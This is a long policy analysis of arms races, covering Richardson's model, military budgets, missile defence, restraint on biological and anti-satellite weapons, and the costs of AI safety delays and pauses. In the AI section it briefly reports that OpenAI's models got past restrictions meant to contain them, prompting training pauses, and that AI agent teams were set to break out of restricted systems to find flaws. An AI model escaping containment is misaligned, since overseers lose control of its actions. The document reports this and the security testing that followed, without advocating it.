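The equation also predicts how a rival responds when only one state's grievance changes. If A's grievance rises from 2 to 3 in the first example, A's arms rise from 10 to 13.3, and B's arms rise to 11.7 even though its own grievance is unchanged. If B had not reacted, A's arms would have risen only to 12.5, so a quarter of A's build-up is a response to B's increase.

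Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. The combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases fit his equation almost perfectly. But there were only four increases, and many other patterns of accelerating growth would have fit about as well. Combining the two alliances' budgets also hides who was reacting to whom.

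Later tests of the equation on pairs of rivals have been disappointing. Tests on the United States and the Soviet Union generally found that each side's budget followed its own previous budget more closely than it followed its rival's. Studies of India and Pakistan give the equation more support, while studies of Greece and Turkey contradict one another.

Rivals may respond to each other even when statistical tests find only weak evidence of it. Budgets change slowly because governments pay for equipment such as submarines over many years, and the usual data record equipment when a state pays for it, not when it arrives. States also react to what they believe about a rival. When the CIA raised its estimates of Soviet military spending in 1976, a test using those figures would have shown a sudden Soviet build-up, although the number of Soviet tanks and missiles had hardly changed.

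### What current budgets suggest

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). It has risen for 11 years in a row. The United States spent $954 billion and China an estimated $336 billion.

| State | Change in military spending, 2016–2025 | Share of output in 2016 | Share of output in 2025 |
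|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Taiwan | +59% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| India | +39% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Pakistan | +19% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Russia | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Poland | +207% | 1.9% | 4.5% |

China and the United States do not seem to match each other's military spending. China's spending rose by 62% but stayed at 1.7% of output, so China could have been spending a fixed share of a growing economy, whatever the United States did. In 2025 American spending fell by 7.5% while Chinese spending rose by 7.4%. SIPRI attributes the American fall mainly to a sharp reduction in military aid to other countries, which it counts as spending by the donor. A researcher applying Richardson's equation might mistake that fall for American restraint.

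Military spending in India and Pakistan rose at more similar rates in 2025, by 9% and 11%. The fighting between them in May of that year could have produced these increases even if neither state was copying the other's budget. Taiwan has another reason to spend more, since President Trump called on it to raise its military spending to 10% of output.

Poland shows the clearest sign of responding to a rival, but it was responding to the invasion of Ukraine rather than to Russian budget figures. Russia now classifies about 79% of its defence budget, so its neighbours have little to respond to except what its army does.

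Some states do not match a rival's build-up even when it is obvious. The Kiel Institute (2025) describes how Britain kept its budget balanced in the 1930s and held back from a large increase in arms while Germany rearmed. In Richardson's model, Britain had a high value of a, the coefficient for the burden of a state's own arms spending.

Spending can also fall on all sides. *Military Spending in IMF Fiscal Policy Advice*, from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, reports that the military share of world output nearly halved from its Cold War peak after the Soviet Union collapsed. The equation predicts such a decline when a major rival disappears, but the decline is weak evidence of whether B would disarm if A disarmed voluntarily.

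Arms races tend to precede wars. Ilzetzki cites a study by Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, who find that war is more likely between rivals that have both increased their military spending rapidly for several years. He advises caution in interpreting this, because rivals may race when they already expect a war.

### From military budgets to protection and precautions

The findings on growth apply best to protective measures that use ordinary labour and materials. Building shelters or stockpiling masks would probably affect output much as other government purchases do, with a small cost at first and a larger one once the state has to repay its debts. Vaccine research and cyber defence resemble military research, and may lead private firms to do more research. Rivals would also get some of that benefit, which matters less for a vaccine than for a weapon.

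The evidence on military spending applies poorly to AI precautions. Whether spending slows growth only mildly depends partly on whether the economy can produce more when the government buys more, which is difficult when chips and researchers are scarce. Economic statistics also count the wages of people who test an AI system as output, but omit the better model that the same computing power could have trained. A government could therefore fall behind in AI without seeing any loss in its national accounts.

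The evidence on matching is even less applicable to AI precautions. Richardson's k describes how strongly a state arms when its rival arms. The equivalent for precautions could be positive, if B becomes more careful when A does, or negative, if B takes A's caution as a chance to get ahead. We cannot tell which from decades of military budgets, because they record rivals adding to a danger rather than holding back from one. SIPRI can compare the arms spending of most of the world's states, but nobody publishes a comparable series for months of delay or hours of testing. Even spending on protection is hard to trace, since much of it is in the budgets of hospitals, power companies and police forces.

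## Historical cases of defence and restraint

Missile defence is a better test than budget figures of whether states fear a rival's defences. Budgets rarely show whom a state was arming against, whereas governments have argued about missile defence for sixty years and some of their once-secret papers are now public. The test depends on what the rival said, what it built and when it began. If the rival was already developing a weapon before the missile defence appeared, the defence cannot be why it started.

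### The first missile defences

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to protect 25 American cities with a system called Nike-X. They made their case to President Lyndon Johnson in December 1966. According to the State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966), their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, put the cost at $10 billion over ten years and thought the system might save 30 to 50 million lives. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that the Soviet Union would add missiles until it could kill as many Americans as before. He expected the United States to then expand its defences, leaving each side no better off after spending $31 billion to $40 billion.

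Johnson asked whether the United States would be better off if the Soviet Union did not react. McNamara said it would, but called the absence of a Soviet reaction "inconceivable". Wheeler thought that nobody could predict the reaction. In Richardson's equation, McNamara and Wheeler disagreed about k, the strength of a rival's response.

The best evidence for McNamara's view was how the United States had reacted to the missile defence around Moscow. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* explains that American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether a second Soviet system, in the northwest of the country, was meant to stop missiles or aircraft. McNamara planned for the worse case, in which the Soviet Union would defend its major cities against missiles by the early 1970s. His programme included faster development of Poseidon, a new submarine missile,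 and production of Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three separately aimed warheads. The second system turned out to be for aircraft, and the Soviet Union finished only 64 launchers for missile defence, all around Moscow, while the United States added thousands of warheads.

In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara admitted that the United States had overreacted. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A Soviet defence would have had to stop more than four-fifths of the weapons to prevent that. But he also said that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case", and a state that plans this way will respond to a defence it only suspects.

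The Air Force chief, General John McConnell, argued in Austin that Soviet defences had not been entirely wasted, because they had forced the United States to spend heavily. The United States had spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on decoys and other aids to get missiles past interceptors, while McNamara thought a full Soviet defence would cost $20 billion to $25 billion. The new American missiles cost far more than the decoys, but they also gave the United States more warheads to aim at the Soviet Union, which did not benefit Moscow.

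The Soviet missile build-up fits McNamara's account less well. In 1965 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 250 of its SS-11 missiles by mid-1968. A year later the estimate had risen to 320 to 400, although the United States had not yet decided to deploy a defence. The Soviet Union was far behind in missiles and probably would have tried to catch up even without an American defence.

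In June 1967, President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Benjamin Read's summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, reports that Johnson had held back full development of missile defences to give talks a chance, but still had no date for them three months after proposing them. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons, not defences, caused the tension, and that he was shocked to hear McNamara describe offensive weapons as cheaper. He wanted to settle Vietnam and the Middle East first.

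Kosygin's position is understandable, since interceptors don't kill anyone in the rival country. But his government was the one building missile defences at the time, and it took the opposite position in the 1980s, when the United States had the more ambitious programme.

In September 1967, McNamara announced a thin missile defence against China. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned in the same speech of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" in which the Soviet Union would build enough missiles to cancel out a heavy American defence. Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, had noted that the thin defence would also protect American missiles against a Soviet attack.

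*The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (Halperin, 2011) attributes the decision to bureaucratic and domestic politics. The Austin notes support this explanation. McNamara estimated that about 40% of Congress strongly favoured a defence and 25% opposed it, and he warned Johnson that refusing one would be very difficult politically.

Supporters also saw the system as something to bargain with. A RAND expert told Time, in *The Missing Card*, that the United States had been missing a card in its dealings with Moscow and now had one. He may have been right, because the Soviet Union agreed to talks in June 1968, days after the Senate voted to fund the system. *Good Fear, Bad Fear*, from the Dutch research institute HCSS, calls fear that brings a rival to negotiate "good fear" and fear that makes it escalate "bad fear". American defences may have caused both. By 1968 the Soviet Union was also close to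 matching the American missile force, which made limits easier for it to accept.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. The United States closed its site in North Dakota within months of completing it, after spending about $6 billion. The treaty stopped the race in defences but not in warheads. The number of American warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s and the Soviet number grew faster, partly because a companion agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The treaty should have slowed this build-up more if fear of the other side's defences had been its main cause.

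### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the claim that it bankrupted Moscow

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. Soviet leaders immediately accused him of trying to remove their ability to retaliate after an American first strike, the danger shown in the example of the eight interceptors. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences.

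The literature on SDI has relied almost exclusively on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) instead uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry.

Most of the projects in the Soviet response were old, although at first it seems to have been a programme on the same scale. In July 1985 the government approved two large packages of research and development, one for ground-based defences and one for space weapons. It had already approved the new missile defence for Moscow in 1978, and work on Skif, an orbital laser for attacking satellites, had started in 1976. The space package even included the Mir space station and nearly every Soviet rocket and satellite project, probably because this made it easier for the defence industry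 to get resources.

One new Soviet project was a direct response to an American weapon that was not part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In November 1984 the Soviet Union approved Kontakt, a rocket that a fighter aircraft would launch at satellites, two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon.

Arms control soon undercut the Soviet plan to match SDI. After the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, officials removed anything resembling a weapons test from the first flight of the Skif spacecraft. A software error kept it from reaching orbit in May 1987, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

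The Soviet Union planned cheaper ways to defeat a shield. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In July 1987 the Defense Council considered faster-burning rockets, decoys, missiles that would split into many targets early in flight, and weapons against American satellites, most of which used proven technology. The government put none of the missile countermeasures into service, because they were meant for use only if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. But the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI. In December 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

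Podvig's evidence weighs heavily against the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union. He finds it unlikely that the Soviet response put any measurable stress on the economy, since few of the projects were new and most never got beyond paper research. Military spending was already a heavy burden, but he finds no evidence that SDI added to it substantially. Moving money to civilian uses became prominent in internal Soviet discussions only in about 1988, after the main decisions about SDI. The United States, which moved first, spent about $30 billion on the programme in ten years without deploying a shield, probably much more than the Soviet Union spent in response.

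Podvig also disputes the more careful claim that Soviet leaders made concessions because they foresaw a race they could not afford. The Soviet Union agreed to resume arms talks in November 1984, before its planners had specifically considered the effect of SDI. He finds no sign that its leaders ever considered trading missiles for limits on SDI.

Reykjavik is the hardest event to reconcile with Podvig's view. The Soviet Union offered far-reaching cuts there and withdrew them when Reagan refused to limit SDI, which could be seen as an attempted trade. Podvig thinks Moscow wanted the cuts anyway and saw SDI as an obstacle to them. The later treaty supports him, since Moscow signed it without getting any limits on SDI. Kataev's papers are one official's collection and cannot show everything Soviet leaders feared, but they are better evidence than the memoirs both sides of the debate used before.

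### From the end of the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and did so six months later. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 the two countries signed a treaty cutting their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by 2012. But Russia abandoned START II, an agreement not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles.

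In 2018 Putin unveiled several new delivery systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear torpedo and Avangard, a missile-launched glider that can manoeuvre around defences. He presented them as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. But Avangard appears to descend from Albatros, a project that Podvig dates to 1987. The Soviet Union tested the Albatros glider twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, calling it a response to American missile defence. The project therefore began before the withdrawal, though the withdrawal may explain why Russia kept funding it.

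The American shield that supposedly threatened Russia's nuclear force eventually had 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, while Russia deployed about 1,500 strategic warheads. Like McNamara, Russian planners were preparing for the larger shield their rival might build later. Such a shield became American policy in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a defence, now called Golden Dome, against attacks by any foe, including a major power.

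China's nuclear force, by contrast, grew as Glaser and Fetter had expected, but missile defence may not have been the main cause. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 nuclear warheads of all kinds in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024. Most of this growth came almost two decades after the United States left the treaty. By then China was much richer, its relations with Washington were worse, and American conventional weapons posed a greater threat to its missiles.

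When Trump set out his plans for Golden Dome in May 2025, China and Russia responded differently. TRT World's *China reckons US 'Golden Dome' plan risks space militarisation* quotes a Chinese spokeswoman who said the project had "clear offensive implications", while the Kremlin called it a "sovereign matter" for the United States and noted that there were no details yet.

Russia soon hardened its language. By January 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of its security council, was calling the project "highly provocative", according to Fox News' *Russia reportedly slams Trump's Golden Dome as 'provocative'*. He said it contradicted the link between offensive and defensive arms, which is close to the argument that Kosygin had resisted in 1967. In May, China and Russia objected in a joint statement that the system was meant to destroy missiles even "before they are launched", according to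 Reuters' *US 'Golden Dome' plan is threat to stability, say China and Russia* (2026). They were therefore objecting to a first strike as much as to a shield. In October a Russian foreign ministry official said the United States would soon place strike weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *The US Plans to Deploy Strike Weapons in Space, Foreign Ministry Says* (2026).

Much of Golden Dome did not yet exist. Militarnyi's *Pentagon Excludes SpaceX from Golden Dome Interceptor Competition* (2026) reported in December that the Pentagon was still choosing among companies to develop orbital interceptors. The strength of Russia's protests is therefore a poor measure of the system's progress. Russia also had another reason to protest, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired early in 2026.

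The two sides' words and actions are hardest to reconcile in space. In September 2026 the US Space Force confirmed that it had put weapons into orbit (CNA, *China urges US to 'stop preparing for war in outer space'*, 2026). China urged the United States to stop its military build-up there, and Chinese state media warned of a global arms race (The Straits Times, *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race*, 2026).

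*China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reports that China tested a satellite-based weapon of its own about six weeks later. An automated digest of another news report, Head Topics' *China Conducts Rare Space-Based Missile Interception Test Using Shiyan-33*, adds that the satellite fired an interceptor at a ballistic missile launched from Earth. These details need confirmation. If they are right, China launched the satellite in March, six months before the American announcement and ten months after Trump set out his plans. Weapons of this kind usually take years to develop, so China had probably started before Golden Dome. The test will still make it easier for supporters of Golden Dome to argue that the United States needs it, and Golden Dome gives China a reason to continue developing such weapons.

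The same digest cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. That would average $60 billion a year, or about 6% of American military spending in 2025 and 0.2% of national output. If rivals respond by adding missiles, as McNamara expected, the United States could spend this much without becoming much safer.

### Renouncing biological weapons

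A state can also give up a weapon before others do. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research on them to defence. By 1973 it had destroyed its stockpile, without waiting for any other state to do the same.

The United States gave up little by renouncing germ weapons. They act slowly and depend on the weather, and it could threaten nuclear retaliation instead. Germ weapons were also cheap enough for much poorer states to make, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage them.

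The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned developing and stockpiling these weapons but provided for no inspections. It then expanded its programme in secret. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

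Nixon's decision did not cause the Soviet programme, which dated from the 1920s, but the programme's expansion after 1972 has two plausible explanations. The Soviet Union may have wanted an advantage that its rival had given up, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or it may have believed that the United States was cheating, as in a trust dilemma. The United States had visibly turned part of its main research centre over to cancer research, but defensive work on germs can look much like offensive work. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American double agents fed Moscow false reports of a secret programme, which would have undermined the United States' own signal of restraint.

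The United States suffered no Soviet biological attack after renouncing its germ weapons, but for years it faced a larger threat than it knew about. Keeping those weapons would have done little to protect Americans from Soviet ones. Vaccines, better detection and better intelligence would have helped more, and the renunciation allowed all three.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises, and Boris Yeltsin extended them the following January. The two sides took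 thousands of weapons out of service without negotiating a treaty.

Both governments wanted much of this anyway. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the short-range American weapons in Germany no longer had an obvious purpose. Gorbachev had just survived a coup attempt, and Soviet nuclear weapons were spread across republics that were breaking away. Bush's offer gave him a reason to bring them back to Russia without appearing to give in. A formal treaty might have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three months of the offer.

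Each side could see ships, bases and some of the withdrawals, but neither could count the warheads the other kept in storage. The agreement has weakened with time. The United States has about 200 tactical nuclear weapons, while estimates for Russia run from 1,000 to 2,000. Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear warheads for land-based short-range missiles. But in May 2026, Reuters reported that Russia had released what it said was footage of troops loading nuclear warheads onto Iskander launchers, which fire such missiles.

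Bush's decision still looks sound because it removed some of the weapons most at risk of theft or unauthorised use during the Soviet collapse. Russia's later advantage in tactical weapons might matter in a war in Europe, although the United States could rebuild part of its force.

### Two pledges not to test anti-satellite weapons

In August 1983 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing weapons against satellites. The announcement continued earlier Soviet efforts to ban weapons in space and was not a response to SDI, according to Podvig. The United States tested an air-launched rocket twice in 1984 and used one to destroy a satellite in September 1985. In December 1985, two years after the Soviet announcement, Congress disagreed with the president and banned further tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union kept to its own halt.

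The halt to anti-satellite tests still allowed development. It made it harder to modernise an ageing Soviet system, but the defence industry fought off the foreign ministry's attempts to cancel the work, and the new version entered service in April 1991.

The United States made a similar pledge in April 2022, when it promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites this way, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States again gave up little, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite with such a missile, and it could still test missiles without hitting anything. It also had much to lose from debris, since it depended on satellites more than any other state.

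By the end of 2023, nearly 40 states had made the same commitment as the United States not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Most were American allies that had no such weapon. China, Russia and India, the only other states to have carried out these tests, had not made the commitment. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call for such a commitment, with Russia and China voting against and India abstaining. Other states can easily detect a violation because they can track the debris. But the pledge does not cover weapons fired from orbit, which both the United States and China reportedly had by late 2026.

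### What the first movers gained and lost

| First move | What the first mover gave up | Could rivals see it? | Did they match it? | Was the first mover worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile defence, 1960s | The money it cost | Partly, and they overestimated it | The US added warheads, then planned a shield | Probably, because it faced more warheads |
| US delay in missile defence, 1967 | A few months | Mostly by being told | No, but talks were agreed in 1968 | No |
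| US missile defence, 1967 | About $6 billion | Yes | Moscow already had a shield, and both later accepted limits | Slightly, though it may have helped bring about the treaty |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons of doubtful use | Partly | No, the Soviet Union expanded its programme in secret | Not in the event, but it faced a hidden threat |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 | About $30 billion | Its aims, but not what it would achieve | Briefly, then with cheap countermeasures | Yes, in money and delayed arms control |
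| Soviet anti-satellite tests, 1983 | Tests of an ageing system | Yes | After two years, through Congress | Slightly |
| US nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Thousands of weapons it no longer needed | Partly | Yes, within eight days, though not permanently | No at the time, perhaps slightly now |
| US exit from the ABM Treaty, 2002 | Limits on Russian defences, and START II | Yes | Partly, with weapons that in some cases were older | Unclear |
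| Golden Dome, 2025 | Perhaps $1.2 trillion over 20 years | Partly | China has reportedly tested a space interceptor | Too early to tell |
| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | A type of test it did not need | Yes | By allies, but not by its main rivals | No clear loss |

How easily restraint could be verified does not explain whether rivals matched it. The 2022 anti-satellite pledge is the easiest to verify, but America's main rivals did not join. Neither side could fully verify the 1991 initiatives, yet Moscow responded within days because it also wanted to withdraw its weapons. Verification mattered more for detecting cheating. Better inspection might have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but each government would have had to open sensitive laboratories. The same trade-off between verification and secrecy makes other arms agreements rare.

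The states in the five cases of restraint also gave up little. Governments seldom give up a weapon they consider vital, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen to a state that gave up something more valuable, such as a lead in AI.

Famous cases are also a misleading sample. Suppose that states show restraint 100 times, and their rivals match it 15 times, ignore it 80 times and exploit it 5 times. If historians write about all 5 cases of exploitation and only the 5 most successful cases of matched restraint, a reader will conclude that rivals exploit restraint half the time, when the true figure is 5%. The bias could also run the other way if historians record states that suffered badly for their restraint only as losers of a war.

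The ten cases in the table are also not separate tests, because the United States or the Soviet Union made every first move, and in most cases the other was the main rival. Both could retaliate with nuclear weapons throughout, so a mistake about germ weapons or interceptors did not leave either defenceless. A state that fell behind in a technology able to destroy its nuclear forces would not have that protection.

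## Precautions by AI companies and governments: what they cost and who matched them

Whether AI precautions could leave a state that far behind depends first on what they cost.

### What safety rules would cost in money

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the writer Scott Alexander estimates that proposed American rules would cost developers 1% to 2% of what they spend on training their models. The rules he considers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. The largest developers would have to publish their safety policies and not punish whistleblowers. They would also have to test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government if they could.

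Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests. Alexander estimates their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a large company because it would pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add a thousandth at most. Employees of AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, the rules that campaigners would probably want next.

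At the time, the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which Alexander equates with a lead of one to two years. If training costs rise by 2%, a company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large.

Under the same assumption, if a tenfold advantage is worth T years, a rise in costs by a fraction c is equivalent to a delay of T × log₁₀(1 + c) years.

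| Change | American advantage afterwards | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 1% to training costs | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| Rules add 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| Rules double the cost | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| The US sells China advanced chips | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The third row shows the result if Alexander's 1% is ten times too low, and the fourth shows the result if there are also ten such rules. The last row draws on projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if American companies could sell to China directly. These figures cover only new chips, not all the chips in use, so the comparison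 is rough. Chip sales would still reduce the US lead far more than the rules would.

Alexander thinks safety rules might even widen the US lead over China. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their models from theft, which also hinders Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. A small rule that prevents an accident could also spare the industry much harsher rules later.

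### What delay would cost in time

Alexander's figures are rough estimates, some of them from unnamed employees, and the laws he considers require little. The strongest case that precautions are a larger burden than he estimates concerns those that take time. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei considers six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind.

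If every American company waited six weeks and no Chinese company did, the United States would lose between 12% and 23% of its lead over China. Under Alexander's assumptions, a 2% rise in training costs would reduce the lead by less than 1%.

Precautions also take up staff who are hard to replace. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. At $1 million a year each, 100 employees would cost $100 million, or 0.4% of a $25 billion training run. The larger loss is the improvement they would otherwise have made to the next model.

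Repeated waits would shrink a country's AI lead more than a single delay. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help develop a more powerful one. Suppose the United States leads by nine months, American companies wait 75 days at each generation, and Chinese companies do not wait. If each wait delays the next generation by its full length, the lead disappears during the fourth generation. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying on its own, the lead would last 19 generations.

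This example probably overstates the loss, since researchers can do other work while they wait, and Chinese companies that copy American models would have less to copy. But the loss could be greater if AI is doing much of the research, because each lost week would then hold back more progress. Alexander accepts that the worry about China would be relevant if much stricter rules arrived just as China overcame its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s.

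Some of the six weeks will go to work that even a company with no interest in safety would want. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal.

### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped the promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

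Anthropic's new rule roughly matches the results of models of when a company should stop alone, since a clear frontrunner can pause by itself without falling behind and a company in a close race usually cannot. But the rule protects least when a race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut precautions. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its models got past restrictions meant to contain them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety. It halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The Wall Street Journal reported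 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns.

OpenAI used its pause in training to look for security flaws. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they found flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither evaluator had verified this.

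These pauses were more like a carmaker's recall than a voluntary sacrifice. OpenAI had a fault to fix, and continuing could have led to lawsuits, stricter laws and a worse accident. There is no sign that a rival stopped training because OpenAI had.

Any effect on OpenAI's position is also hard to find. In mid-September, a month after OpenAI announced its first pause, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was beating OpenAI. But a two-week pause is too short to explain much of a gap between companies that take months to develop a model. The shelved release may have cost OpenAI more in sales, though a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research.

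### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

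OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would also admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, endorsed the call but thought that research was unlikely to slow down. He suggested that companies might instead keep new capabilities from the public. A company or state that did this would give up little in a race to have the strongest AI, because it could keep improving a model that it did not sell.

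The one commitment that OpenAI promised to match, giving evaluators access, was also the least burdensome. Evaluators take up some staff time and see some secrets, but they do not delay a model unless they find a problem. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic since mid-October, with privileges similar to employees'. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks that neither company has kept it in full, because each has intellectual property to hide. Verification between states involves the same conflict between openness and secrecy.

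Amodei thinks one company's precautions can spread to others without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The evidence for this effect is his own account. If he is right, a careful company attracts better staff, which offsets some of the disadvantage of moving first. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that job applicants have a reason to praise whatever their future employer values, so the other companies may be misled about what matters to recruits.

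### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test than OpenAI's pauses of what a company loses by taking precautions first, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another during testing. Smaller research projects continue, so the company may lose less than six weeks of progress.

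Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading afterwards, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The company had listed the shares at $83 earlier in November, and they had fallen below that price the week before. The stock was so new and volatile that one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs. Investors may also have thought that a company willing to wait must be comfortably ahead.

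The delay will not affect sales for some time. It leaves the current models on sale, and Anthropic had announced two new ones on 9 November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Any loss would appear in 2027, when a competitor might release a stronger model first.

Anthropic also had reasons to slow down that a company that was behind would lack. Karpf points out that when Amodei first called for a slower pace, Anthropic was leading the race, had made a profit for two straight quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown would help preserve its lead. Amodei may still be sincere, but Anthropic's conduct cannot show what a company in third place would do. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders cannot easily check how much.

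By early December, it was too soon to know whether any competitor would delay its own training in response.

### How slowing down together changes the cost

Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let the companies keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. The claim about the companies is plausible, because if three American companies are two months apart and all wait six weeks, they finish in the same order with the same gaps.

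If American companies all agree to wait six weeks, none of them falls behind the others. China still gets six weeks closer to the United States, unless Chinese companies also slow down or the United States finds another way to hold them back.

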